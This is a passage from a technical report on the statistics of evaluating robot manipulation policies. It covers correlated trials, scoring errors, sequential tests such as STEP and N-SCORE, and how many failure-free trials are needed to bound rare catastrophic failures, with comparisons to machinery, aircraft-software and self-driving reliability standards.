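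To check the method, Atreya's team also ran the seven policies exhaustively, 4,284 times in all, and treated the resulting ranking as the truth. The ranking from 612 blind pairs was closer to this reference than the ranking from conventional testing on a standard set of tasks. The comparison somewhat favours RoboArena, since the reference ranking uses tasks chosen by RoboArena's own evaluators. Still, it is decent evidence that a few standard scenes are a poor guide to how general-purpose policies rank across many rooms and tasks.

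Varied scenes probably bring the test closer to the deployment distribution, and no single tester's habits dominate. But evaluators choose tasks that interest them, with unknown frequencies, and each decides what "better" means. The results rank the policies but don't give a failure rate for a kitchen or any other setting.

### Trials from the same session

Suppose a tester runs 100 trials in ten sessions of ten. The lighting, the camera position and the tester's mood stay roughly constant within a session, so outcomes from the same session are more alike than outcomes from different sessions. The 100 trials therefore provide less information than 100 independent trials would.

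The loss is easy to derive. Write σ² = p(1 − p) for the variance of one outcome and r for the correlation between two outcomes from the same session. The total for a session of m trials has m variances and m(m − 1) covariances of size rσ², so its variance is

mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ² = mσ² · [1 + (m − 1)r]

Different sessions are independent, so the n/m session variances add up. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the observed success rate:

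σ² · [1 + (m − 1)r] / n

For independent trials it would be σ²/n. The correlated trials are therefore worth as many independent ones as the effective sample size:

n / [1 + (m − 1)r]

If n = 100 trials are run in groups of m = 10, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of r = 0.2, the effective sample size is 100/2.8, or about 36. If the policy succeeded in 90 of the 100 trials, using this smaller sample size widens the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate from 82.6–94.5% to about 76–96%.

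If each session has its own success rate, the correlation r is the variance of those rates divided by p(1 − p). For a policy that averages 90%, r = 0.2 means that the session rates have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. That is a large spread, but larger shifts happen, as when the shirt-folding policy stopped working after the laboratory was reorganised.

Making sessions longer adds little to the effective sample size. With ten sessions and r = 0.2, it cannot exceed 10/0.2 = 50, even with a thousand trials in each session. Ten sessions of ten trials give an effective sample size of 36. Spreading the same 100 trials over 20 sessions of five raises it to 56, and 50 sessions of two would raise it to 83. An automated station that resets its own scene can run all night, but if nothing in the room changes, all its trials may amount to a single session.

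Rare failures can cluster too, and then even a small r is misleading. If the cup policy is harmless on 49 days out of 50, but smashes something in 5% of trials on the fiftieth, when low sun shines into the camera, its average catastrophic failure rate is 1 in 1,000. A tester who runs 1,000 trials over ten days has an 82% chance of seeing no catastrophe. If the failures were independent, the chance would be 37%. The within-session correlation r is only about 0.05 here, and a tester who saw no failures could not estimate it from the data.

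### When the scorer is wrong

Scoring errors can come from people or from software. *SPECOLA* (2026) examined a benchmark that scores runs automatically by comparing object positions with fixed thresholds. In two runs, a pudding ended up slightly inside a basket but away from the middle. The benchmark counted one run as a success by 0.056 mm and the other as a failure by 14.9 mm, although the pudding's final positions differed by less than its width.

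The choice of when to stop a run also affects its score. In a Toyota task that involved turning a mug the right way up, the policies did better on the physical robot than in simulation, which is unusual. The simulator stopped each run at a time limit, while a human operator decided when to end each physical run. When Barreiros and colleagues applied the simulator's time limit to the physical runs, the success rate fell close to the low rate in simulation.

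They also measured how often people disagree by having a separate group of reviewers rescore about 27% of nearly 2,700 physical runs. The reviewers' verdict on success differed from the original in 2.31% of the runs, and their answers to the detailed questions differed in 6.25% of cases. The team also corrected five runs in which the recorded outcome contradicted the answers. The disagreement rates do not show which scorer was right, but they come from an unusually careful laboratory.

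An error rate of one or two percent hardly affects a comparison between policies that fail often. It overwhelms a rare failure. Let q be the true failure rate, s the share of real failures that the scorer catches, and f the share of successes that the scorer wrongly flags as failures. The expected share of flagged trials is

sq + f(1 − q)

Suppose the true failure rate is q = 0.1%, and the scorer flags s = 90% of real failures and f = 1% of successes. On average, correctly flagged failures make up 0.09% of trials and false alarms make up 0.999%. The measured failure rate is then about 1.09%, roughly eleven times the true rate, and only about one flagged trial in twelve is a real failure.

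If s and f are known, solving for q corrects the estimate:

q = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

Here the formula gives (1.089% − 1%)/0.89 = 0.1%, which is the true rate. Epidemiologists use the same formula for imperfect diagnostic tests. It works well for policies that fail often. For example, true failure rates of 30% and 50% would appear as 27.7% and 45.5%, and the formula recovers the true rates. Even without correction, the two policies stay in the same order if the scorer makes errors at the same rates for both, which is another reason for blinding.

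For rare failures the formula is unreliable, because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. In a test of 1,000 trials, the scorer flags about 11 on average, but counts as low as 8 or as high as 14 are common. In about 35% of such tests the count is 9 or fewer, which makes the corrected failure rate negative. Estimating a rate of 0.1% with a standard error of 0.05 percentage points would take about 4,000 trials with a perfect scorer and about 54,000 with this one.

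That calculation assumes that f is known exactly. If the evaluator believes f is 1% but it is really 0.9%, the estimate is off by 0.11 percentage points, which is more than the whole failure rate. Measuring f to within a standard error of 0.05 points would take about 40,000 runs already known to be successes. The error rates also have to stay constant, and they probably won't, since scorers get tired and some policies produce more endings that are hard to score. When s is close to f, the scorer cannot tell failures from successes, and the denominator approaches zero.

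Checking the flagged trials again takes much less work. In 10,000 trials the scorer would flag about 109, of which nine would be real failures. A second person can watch 109 videos in an afternoon and throw out the false alarms. The tenth real failure is harder to find because it is among the 9,891 trials that the scorer marked as successes.

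## When can an evaluation stop early?

A laboratory comparing a new cup policy with the old one usually fixes the number of trials in advance. If the new policy is far better, most of those trials will be unnecessary, but the test will probably fail to detect a slight improvement. Checking the results after every trial and stopping once they are clear could avoid both problems, but repeated checking makes ordinary statistical tests invalid. Sequential tests remain valid under repeated checking, and several now exist for robot policies.

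### Comparisons of a fixed size

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, here that the two policies have the same success rate, and declares a difference only if the results would be unlikely under it. The significance level, usually 5%, is the probability of declaring a difference when there is none (a false positive). Power is the probability of detecting a difference of a given size when it exists, and evaluators often aim for 80%. If the true success rates are p₁ and p₂, with average p̄, the standard formula for the number of trials per policy is

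n = [1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

| True success rates | Trials per policy |
|---|---|
| 50% and 90% | 20 |
| 60% and 80% | 82 |
| 60% and 70% | 356 |
| 60% and 65% | 1,471 |

The formula makes no allowance for trials that share a session or for several comparisons at once.

*RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, recommends at least 100 runs per task to distinguish policies whose success rates differ by less than ten percentage points. It bases this on the uncertainty interval for a single success rate, which is about ±10 points after 100 runs. But the difference between two policies depends on two uncertain success rates. With 100 trials per policy, the chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 70% is only about 32%.

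### Paired trials

If both policies run in the same scenes, as in the blind comparisons of the previous section, the evaluator can use McNemar's test, which counts only the scenes where one policy succeeds and the other fails. If the policies are equally good, either one is equally likely to be the one that succeeds in each of these scenes.

Suppose an old policy and a new one run in the same 50 scenes. Both succeed in 30, both fail in 8, only the new policy succeeds in 10, and only the old one succeeds in 2. The new policy's success rate is 80% and the old one's is 64%. Twelve tosses of a fair coin would split 10–2 or more unevenly with probability 3.9% (the p-value), so the difference is significant at the 5% level. If the evaluator ignored the pairing and compared 40 out of 50 with 32 out of 50, the p-value would be about 7.5%, and the same trials would be inconclusive.

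Pairing saves the most trials when the policies tend to fail in the same scenes. In the earlier comparison of 60% and 70% success rates, the test needs about 359 scenes if the policies' outcomes in a scene are unrelated, which is nearly the same as the unpaired figure. It needs about 155 if the better policy alone succeeds in 15% of scenes and the worse one alone in 5%.

### Many comparisons

Comparing every pair of five policies takes ten tests. If all five are equally good, ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 40% of the time. The probability of at least one false positive is called the family-wise error rate. Here it is somewhat lower than 40% because the pairs share data, but it is still far above 5%.

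The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each of the ten comparisons must then meet a 0.5% level, and distinguishing 60% from 70% requires 605 trials per policy instead of 356.

Holm's procedure gives the same protection against false positives as the Bonferroni correction but can find more results significant. It compares the smallest of K p-values with 5%/K, the next with 5%/(K − 1), and so on, counting each as significant until one exceeds its threshold. For three comparisons with p-values of 1%, 2% and 4%, Bonferroni's threshold of 1.67% makes only the first significant, while Holm's thresholds of 1.67%, 2.5% and 5% make all three significant.

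### What goes wrong when the evaluator keeps looking

Repeated looks at one comparison are also multiple tests. Suppose two policies are equally good, and an evaluator runs McNemar's test after every scene in which only one of them succeeds, intending to stop as soon as the result is significant at 5%. The first chance comes after six such scenes, if all six favour the same policy. That has a probability of 2/64, or 3.1%. The next comes after nine scenes, with a split of 8–1. To get there without having stopped at six, the single loss must fall among the first six scenes, which can happen in 6 ways for each policy and adds 12/512, or 2.3%. Continuing in the same way gives this table:

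| Scenes that favour one policy | Split that stops the test | Added false positives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6–0 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 9 | 8–1 | 2.3% | 5.5% |
| 12 | 10–2 | 1.6% | 7.1% |
| 15 | 12–3 | 1.1% | 8.2% |
| 17 | 13–4 | 1.6% | 9.7% |
| 20 | 15–5 | 0.9% | 10.7% |

A single test after the twentieth scene has a false-positive rate of 4.1%. Checking after every scene raises it to 10.7%, and an evaluator who keeps checking with no limit on the number of trials is certain to find a "significant" difference eventually. Statisticians call this problem optional stopping. A researcher acting in good faith has the same problem if they get a p-value of 8% after 20 trials and decide to run ten more.

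Snyder and colleagues found the same inflation in the false-positive rate in simulation when they applied Barnard's test, a powerful fixed-sample-size test for comparing two success rates, after every trial. Dividing the 5% error rate among all the checks with a Bonferroni correction made the test valid again, but left it with much less power than tests designed for repeated checking.

### Wald's test and a reliability demonstration

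Abraham Wald published the first general sequential test, the sequential probability ratio test, in 1945. An evaluator uses it to choose between two exact hypotheses. After each trial, the evaluator divides the probability of the results so far under one hypothesis by their probability under the other, and stops when the ratio is large or small enough.

Suppose the maker of the cup robot wants to show that its catastrophic failure rate is 0.1% per trial and not 1%, with a 5% chance of error either way. After s harmless trials and f failures, the ratio is

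Λ = (0.999/0.99)^s · (0.001/0.01)^f

Wald's rule is to decide for 0.1% when Λ reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19, to decide for 1% when it falls to 1/19, and otherwise to run another trial. A harmless trial multiplies Λ by only 1.009, whereas a failure divides it by ten. Taking logarithms turns the rule into two straight lines:

decide for 0.1% when s ≥ 325.4 + 254.4 · f

decide for 1% when s ≤ 254.4 · f − 325.4

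If there are no failures, 326 harmless trials are enough, and each failure adds about 254 to the requirement. One failure can't end the demonstration, even on the first trial, but it raises the requirement to 580 harmless trials. A second failure ends the demonstration if it comes before the 184th harmless trial.

A robot with a true failure rate of 0.1% passes without a failure 72% of the time. A robot with a true failure rate of 1% passes without a failure 3.8% of the time, and about 5% of the time when passes with one or more failures are included. The test averages about 410 trials for the 0.1% robot and about 240 for the 1% robot. A fixed-size test with the same error limits would take about 630 trials and allow two failures. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same two error rates takes fewer trials on average at either failure rate.

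The result depends on the two rates the maker chose beforehand. A run of 326 failure-free trials is about 19 times more likely at a failure rate of 0.1% than at 1%, but it would also be unsurprising at 0.2% or 0.3%, so it does not establish that the rate is 0.1% or lower. (The next section covers the bounds that failure-free trials do support.) Smaller rates also require proportionally longer tests. Deciding between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 takes 3,270 failure-free trials, or about 55 hours at one trial a minute.

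### STEP

Wald's test doesn't directly fit a comparison of two policies, because the evaluator doesn't know either success rate. The hypothesis that the new policy is no better than the old one includes every pair of rates in which the new policy's rate is equal or lower, such as 30% for both, 90% for both, or 40% for the new policy and 80% for the old. Snyder and colleagues designed their test, STEP, to limit false positives for all these pairs at once.

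The evaluator first chooses an error level, say 5%, and a maximum number of trials per policy, say 50. STEP tracks only three numbers: the trials so far and each policy's successes. Before the first trial, a computer sorts every possible combination of these numbers into "the new policy is better", "the old policy is better" and "continue". It does this one trial at a time:

1. It assumes that both policies have the same success rate, since equal rates are the hardest case, and calculates how likely each combination is. It repeats this for about 100 values of the common rate.
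2. It marks as many combinations as possible as grounds for stopping, provided that the accumulated false-positive probability stays within a budget at every one of these rates.
3. It removes the stopped cases and moves on to the next trial.

The budget grows evenly, by 5%/50 = 0.1 percentage points per trial, so the test can use at most 2 points in the first 20 trials. Using more of the budget early would end easy comparisons sooner but leave less for close ones. At some borderline combinations of counts, the test stops only with a certain probability, so that it can use the budget exactly. During the evaluation, the tester only has to look up the current counts. If the test reaches the maximum number of trials without a decision, it has failed to find a difference, which is not evidence that the policies are equal.

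For their comparisons, Snyder's team mostly collected a full batch of trials and then worked out where each test would have stopped. They compared STEP with two earlier kinds of sequential test. Lai's test also needs a maximum number of trials but relies on a normal approximation. Turner and Grünwald's test needs no maximum. The last three columns give trials per policy:

| Comparison | Success rates | Maximum | STEP | Lai | Turner–Grünwald |
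|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel (robot) | 56% / 92% | 50 | 19 | 17 | 20 |
| Cleaning up a spill (robot) | 28% / 80% | 50 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Carrot on a plate (robot) | 68% / 76% | 100 | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| Spoon on a towel (simulation) | 8% / 39% | 500 | 36 | 36 | 33 |
| Eggplant in a basket (simulation) | 40% / 56% | 500 | 131 | 125 | 192 |
| Stacking cubes (simulation) | 0% / 3% | 500 | 225 | 417 | 329 |

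The towel test compared two stages of one training run, and the spill test compared one policy on familiar and unfamiliar objects. In both, any of the three statistical tests would have saved more than half of the 50 trials per policy. Raising the maximum from 50 to 500 trials moved STEP's stopping point only from 19 to 23 trials in the towel test and from 8 to 13 in the spill test.

The carrot test compared two publicly available policies, Octo and OpenVLA. Their running success rates were so close that the leader sometimes changed, and 100 trials of each policy did not show which was better. Snyder and colleagues found that if the true rates equalled the observed ones, a near-ideal test given those rates would have about an even chance of reaching a decision within 200 trials per policy, and would need about 500 for an 80% chance. The fixed-size formula gives 494 for the same gap, so no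 stopping rule could reliably settle a comparison this close with far fewer trials.

The headline saving of up to 32% over earlier sequential tests comes from the three simulated tasks combined, where STEP took 392 trials per policy and Lai's test took 578, mostly because of the cube task. On the robots, STEP was about as fast as the other tests. When the team generated 400 new sequences per task with the same success rates, STEP's average saving over the three tasks was 26% against Lai's test and 18% against the other earlier test. STEP's main advantage seems to be handling success rates near 0 or 100%, where Lai's normal approximation is poor.

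The team tested each of the three simulated tasks at the 1% level and added these levels to get 3% for the claim that one policy is better on all three. This is more cautious than necessary. If the claim is false, the policy is not better on at least one task, and the evaluator would have to get a false positive on that task to make the claim. The probability of that is at most 1%.

### Betting on graded scores

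When trials are scored only as success or failure, a policy that drops the cup just short of the rack gets the same zero as one that never moves. *Beyond Binary Success* uses a method called N-SCORE to extend sequential comparison to any score between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of subtasks completed.

The method treats the comparison as a series of bets. A sceptic maintains that the new policy's average score is no higher than the old one's, and a gambler with a stake of 1 bets against this. After each pair of trials, with scores r₁ for the new policy and r₀ for the old one, the stake X changes to

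X · [1 + ξ · (r₁ − r₀)]

The gambler chooses the size of the bet, ξ, between 0 and 1, before seeing the new scores. If the sceptic is right, r₁ − r₀ is zero or negative on average, so the stake isn't expected to grow whatever ξ is. A 1939 theorem by Jean Ville then implies that a stake starting at 1 has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%. If the gambler could reach 20 more than 5% of the time, they could stop there and make a profit on average, which is impossible if the stake isn't expected to grow.

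With ξ = 0.5, each pair in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies the stake by 1.5, and each pair in which only the old one succeeds halves it. Eight wins in a row for the new policy raise the stake from 1 to 25.6, which ends the test. After one loss, it takes ten wins in total. If both policies fail, the stake stays the same under pass/fail scoring, but it grows by a quarter if graded scoring gives the new policy 0.8 and the old one 0.3.

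Large bets grow the stake quickly when the results are one-sided, but a win followed by a loss leaves it smaller than before, so small bets work better when the results are close. N-SCORE sorts the scores so far into a limited number of bins and uses them to estimate the best bet size, ξ. A bad estimate slows the test but doesn't invalidate it. The evaluator doesn't need to set a maximum number of trials and can pause, check the stake, and resume testing later.

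The main experiments reanalysed Toyota's comparison of broadly trained and single-task policies. The graded scores had six to eight levels per task. The totals below cover five tasks and both policies, and count an undecided task at its full number of trials:

| | Fixed size | STEP, success or failure | N-SCORE, graded scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical robot | 500 | 376 | 286 |
| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |

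Stopping early saved 43% of the trials in a fixed-size evaluation on the robot and 70% in simulation. Compared with STEP, the savings were 24% and 53%. On an apple-cutting task, N-SCORE detected a difference after 29 trials per policy, while none of the tests on plain success and failure detected one within 50. On another physical task, neither kind of score led to a decision.

Almost all of this gain comes from the graded scores, not the new method. With plain success and failure, N-SCORE needed 388 trials on the robot and 1,488 in simulation, more than STEP. With the graded scores, an older betting method needed only 260 robot trials. But in a ranking of four policies from RoboArena, the seven-university comparison, N-SCORE separated all four in 1,419 trials, while the older method left two tied after 1,881.

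A policy can also have a higher average score but a lower success rate. Suppose policy A racks the cup 60% of the time and otherwise never moves, so its average score is 0.6. Policy B racks the cup 40% of the time and otherwise drops it on the way, which scores 0.75 each time. B's average is 0.85, so the test would correctly rank B higher, although B succeeds less often and breaks far more cups. *Beyond Binary Success* treats completing 90% of a task as clearly better than standing still, which is reasonable for measuring research progress but not for measuring harm.

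The paper also states its error guarantee as a limit on the probability that the new policy is no better, given that the test has declared it better. Its proof instead shows that a policy that is no better has at most a 5% chance of being declared better. These two probabilities can differ greatly. If one new policy in ten is a real improvement and the test detects 80% of those, then 100 comparisons yield 8 true findings and up to 4.5 false ones, so as many as 36% of the declared improvements may be false.

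### Confidence sequences

The same betting argument can produce a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one after each trial. The probability that they all contain the true value is at least 95%. An evaluator can therefore read the current interval at any time and stop for any reason, whereas an ordinary 95% confidence interval requires the number of trials to be fixed beforehand.

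*Beyond Binary Success* describes a construction by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, the older betting method mentioned above. It runs a separate bet against every candidate value m for the true average. A trial with result x multiplies the stake for m by 1 + λ(x − m), where λ is the size of the bet. If m is the true average, this factor averages 1, so the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. A candidate whose stake gets there is out for good, and the interval consists of the candidates that remain. With λ = 1, each success multiplies the stake against a 50% success rate by 1.5, so eight successes in a row rule it out. With λ = 2, five are enough, but a single failure wipes out the stake. (A two-sided sequence has to share the 5% between bets that the average is higher and bets that it is lower, which takes a few more trials.)

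To compare two policies, the evaluator builds a confidence sequence for the difference between their scores and stops when the current interval no longer contains zero. That interval also gives a range for the size of the difference, which a hypothesis test alone does not.

### Ranking several policies

An evaluator comparing several policies can combine sequential tests with a refined version of Holm's procedure, as *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) does. A Bonferroni correction requires more trials as policies are added, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of policies. *AnyRank* tests each pair with N-SCORE, using a share of the total error budget. When a pair is decided, its share passes to the undecided pairs, which makes them easier to settle. The method also chooses which policy to run next, so that few trials go to pairs with an obvious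 answer. If policy C has lost to B and B has lost to A, the method ranks C below A without a further test.

The evaluator can base the shares on a guess about the ranking, for example from a simulator, as long as they are fixed before the first trial. A bad guess increases the number of trials needed but not the probability of an error anywhere in the ranking. On data from RoboArena and Toyota, Badithela and colleagues report needing up to 50% fewer physical trials than earlier methods with the same guarantee. They also found that, with few trials, the kind of model that robot benchmarks fit to evaluators' preferences can often produce wrong rankings.

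### Independent trials

All these guarantees assume independent trials from one fixed distribution. Snyder's towel test used five starting arrangements, ten times each, so strictly its result applies only to those five. Dependence is stronger in *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated industrial robots do job after job without a reset, because each job starts in the state the last one left. *HolidayFactory 1.0* recommends treating a whole run as one observation or modelling the dependence, and warns that sequential tests need the same care. Early stopping can make the problem worse, because a comparison that ends after 19 trials may have sampled only one morning's light and one tester's habits, which the stopping rule cannot detect.

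### When nothing has happened yet

The experiments that saved many trials either compared policies that differed a lot or used scores that gave information on every trial. Neither condition holds for catastrophic failures. Suppose the old cup policy injures someone or wrecks something once in 1,000 trials and the new one never does. In almost every pair of trials neither policy does any harm, so those pairs add nothing to McNemar's test and leave the gambler's stake at 1. A progress score doesn't help, because it measures how far the cup got, not how close the arm came to the tester's hand. Until one policy has a catastrophe, the harm data are the same for both, and no valid test can favour either one.

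Even after the first catastrophe, the evidence grows slowly. If the gambler bets as much as the rules allow, each catastrophe of the old policy at most doubles the stake, so it takes five of them, with none from the new policy, to get past 20. A test designed for counts, such as STEP, might need slightly fewer. Each of these catastrophes injures someone or wrecks something. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, five of them take about 5,000 trials of each policy, which is nearly a week of running day and night at one trial a minute.

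## How many failure-free trials show that a failure is rare?

If two policies each complete their trials without a failure, the results put an upper bound on each policy's failure rate but don't show which policy is safer. If the trials are independent, the bound at a given confidence level depends only on the number of trials.

### The rule of three

Let q again be the probability that a trial of the cup policy contains a catastrophic failure. The chance that n independent trials are all harmless is (1 − q)^n, which shrinks as q grows. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this chance is exactly 5%:

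(1 − q)^n = 0.05

If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one test in twenty of this length would end without a catastrophe. Taking logarithms gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q)

The numerator is −2.996, and for small q the denominator is almost exactly −q. So n is about 3/q, and the upper bound on q is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, repeated it for surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their series of keyhole operations had no deaths or even no complications. They recommend it for more than 30 patients. With fewer, it is a little too pessimistic. After 20 harmless trials the exact bound is 13.9%, and the rule gives 15%. (The Clopper-Pearson table earlier in this report used two-sided intervals,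 which allow only a 2.5% error on each side. By that convention the upper limit after a clean run is about 3.7/n.)

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, retell Hanley and Lippman-Hand's main example. An established X-ray contrast agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has such a reaction. The upper bound on the new agent's risk is 3/167, or 1.8%, twelve times the risk of the old one. If the two agents were equally risky, 167 patients in a row would escape a reaction 78% of the time. Showing that the new agent is no worse would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction.

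The bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate. Winkler and his co-authors became interested in the problem when the newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate gave a 1.8% probability that she had the disorder, while using their best estimate of that rate gave 5.3%. The cautious bound therefore made it look less likely that she was really ill. A laboratory would make a similar mistake if it treated the upper bound on an old policy's accident rate as the actual rate, because any replacement would then look like a bigger improvement than it is.

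### Trials and robot time

These are the harmless trials that a 95% upper bound requires, with the robot time at one trial a minute:

| Upper bound on q | Harmless trials | Running without a break | In 8-hour days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 5 hours | less than 1 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 50 hours | 6 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 3 weeks | 62 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 5.7 years | 6,240 (about 25 working years) |

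Any laboratory could run the trials in the first row, and those in the second would be a serious but possible project. The trials in the last row would wear out the gripper many times over, and probably no one would still be interested in the policy by the end. A simulator makes each trial easier to run but doesn't reduce the number needed. For failure probabilities near one in a billion, plain random sampling may take billions of simulated runs, as Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) point out in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*.

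Robot papers usually start with a small, fixed number of trials. If the catastrophic failure rate is 1 in 1,000, 20 trials have a 2% chance of including such a failure. Twenty trials will therefore almost always be free of catastrophic failures, whether the rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. That result doesn't even rule out a rate of 1 in 8, since a policy with that rate would complete 20 trials without a catastrophic failure about 7% of the time.

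### When one or two failures occur

A single failure does not ruin the demonstration, but it does lengthen it. The upper bound after k failures is the rate at which k or fewer would have a probability of 5%. When failures are rare and trials are many, their number follows the Poisson distribution with mean m = nq, and the condition for one failure is

e^(−m) · (1 + m) = 0.05

The solution is m = 4.7, so the bound is 4.7/n instead of 3.0/n. For two failures, the bracket also includes the term m²/2, and the solution is m = 6.3.

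| Catastrophic failures | Upper bound on q | Trials for a bound of 0.1% | Robot time at one trial a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 2,995 | 50 hours |
| 1 | 4.7/n | about 4,740 | 79 hours |
| 2 | 6.3/n | about 6,300 | 105 hours |
| 5 | 10.5/n | about 10,500 | 175 hours |
| 10 | 17.0/n | about 17,000 | 283 hours |

The evaluator has to choose the number of trials beforehand. Suppose a laboratory plans 2,995 trials, sees one failure, and continues to 4,740, hoping for no more failures. A policy with a true failure rate of 0.1% now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. If the laboratory also allows a second extension, to 6,300 trials with two failures allowed, the chance rises to 9.4%. Wald's demonstration test, described in the previous section, avoids this by fixing in advance what happens after every possible number of failures.

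Retraining the policy after a failure produces a new policy, so the count of failure-free trials must restart at zero. Even then, a laboratory that tests enough versions will eventually have one pass by chance. If it tests ten versions that each have a failure rate of 0.1%, there is a 40% chance that at least one completes 2,995 trials without a failure.

### Bounds per hour

The rule of three also works for a rate per hour. Suppose catastrophic failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, independently of each other. The probability of none in T hours is e^(−λT), and setting it to 5% gives

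upper bound on λ = 3.0/T

With one failure, the 3.0 becomes 4.7, and with two it becomes 6.3, as before. Fifty failure-free hours bound the rate at 0.06 per hour. The cup robot does 60 trials an hour, so for it this is the same bound as 0.1% per trial. Hours from several robots can be added together if they all run the same policy in comparable conditions. For example, ten robots working 300 hours each give the same bound as one robot working 3,000 hours.

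A constant failure rate is a strong assumption for a machine. The rate may change as a gripper wears, and it may differ between an empty kitchen and one with children in it. A fleet that logs most of its hours at night, when nobody is near the arms, could show a low hourly failure rate and still be dangerous when people are nearby.

### The rates that machinery standards ask for

The international standard ISO 13849-1 covers the safety-related parts of a machine's controls. It grades each safety function by its probability of dangerous failure per hour, in five performance levels from a to e. The last column gives the failure-free running time that would show, with 95% confidence, that a function's rate is below the top of its band:

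| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free robot-years |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 3.4 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 114 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 342 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,420 |

Showing that a robot meets the level d rate of 10⁻⁶ failures per hour takes three million failure-free hours. One robot would have to run day and night for 342 years, or a thousand robots for about four months.

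Engineers calculate a safety function's rate of dangerous failures rather than estimating it from failure-free trials. A safety function does one narrow job, such as cutting the power to the arm when someone opens a gate, and a dangerous failure is a fault that leaves it unable to do that job. The calculation uses failure data for the components, the redundancy in the circuit, and the share of faults that the machine's self-checks catch.

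None of this applies to a learned policy, because nobody has a table of failure rates for the parts of a neural network and the standard's bands do not describe task errors. Every safety function can work correctly while the policy pours boiling water over someone's hand, as long as the arm stays within its permitted speed and force. A robot can therefore have a level d stop function and a policy that hurts someone once a month. If a buyer wanted evidence that the policy itself causes harm less than once in a million hours, the cup robot would need about 180 million harmless trials.

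*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related software, recommends statistical testing but recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

### Butler and Finelli on life-critical software

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) works out what such a demonstration would take for aircraft. It considers maximum failure probabilities of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for flights of one to ten hours.

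They assume that the software fails on each input with the same small probability, which gives the constant hourly rate described above. A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight means an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or about 1.14 million years, between failures. With 10,000 units running in parallel, the first failure would still take 114 years on average. A failure-free test would have to run three times as long to give a 95% upper bound equal to that failure rate.

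Butler and Finelli also considered two ways around the problem. The first is to extrapolate from repairs. Developers test a program, fix each bug they find, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the line. In an earlier experiment that they reanalysed, the failure probability of one program fell from 98% per input after the first bug fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend held, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of testing.

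The second way is redundancy. If three separately written programs each fail on one input in a million, and a majority vote decides the output, the system fails only when at least two are wrong together. If their failures are independent, the probability is about 3 in a trillion. But that independence needs testing. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would allow. Even a test without simultaneous failures would prove little, because if they occurred once in ten million hours, a century of testing would most likely show none. A robot maker who adds a second network to check the policy also needs evidence that the two fail independently, especially if both use the same camera.

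Butler and Finelli's conclusion is about extreme requirements. They call anything below 10⁻⁷ failures per hour ultrareliable and anything above 10⁻³ low reliability. The cup robot with one catastrophe in every 10,000 trials has an hourly rate of 6 in 1,000, which they would call low reliability, and about 500 failure-free hours would be enough to bound it. Testing can also run faster than normal use. A household robot that racks a cup every ten minutes can rack ten hours' worth of cups in one hour of laboratory trials. They discuss this kind of acceleration but expect little from it in aircraft, whose control software handles ten or more inputs a second. It speeds up testing of a kitchen robot, but only by a factor of about ten, and only for failures that depend on the number of cups and not on the time spent switched on near people.

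### Kalra and Paddock on test miles

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation did the calculation for self-driving cars. Each mile is a trial, and the benchmarks are the American rates for 2013, which were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. Their hypothetical test fleet has 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

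| To show with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| that the rate is no higher than the human rate, if there are no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| what the rate is, to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| that a rate 20% below the human one is lower (80% power) | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

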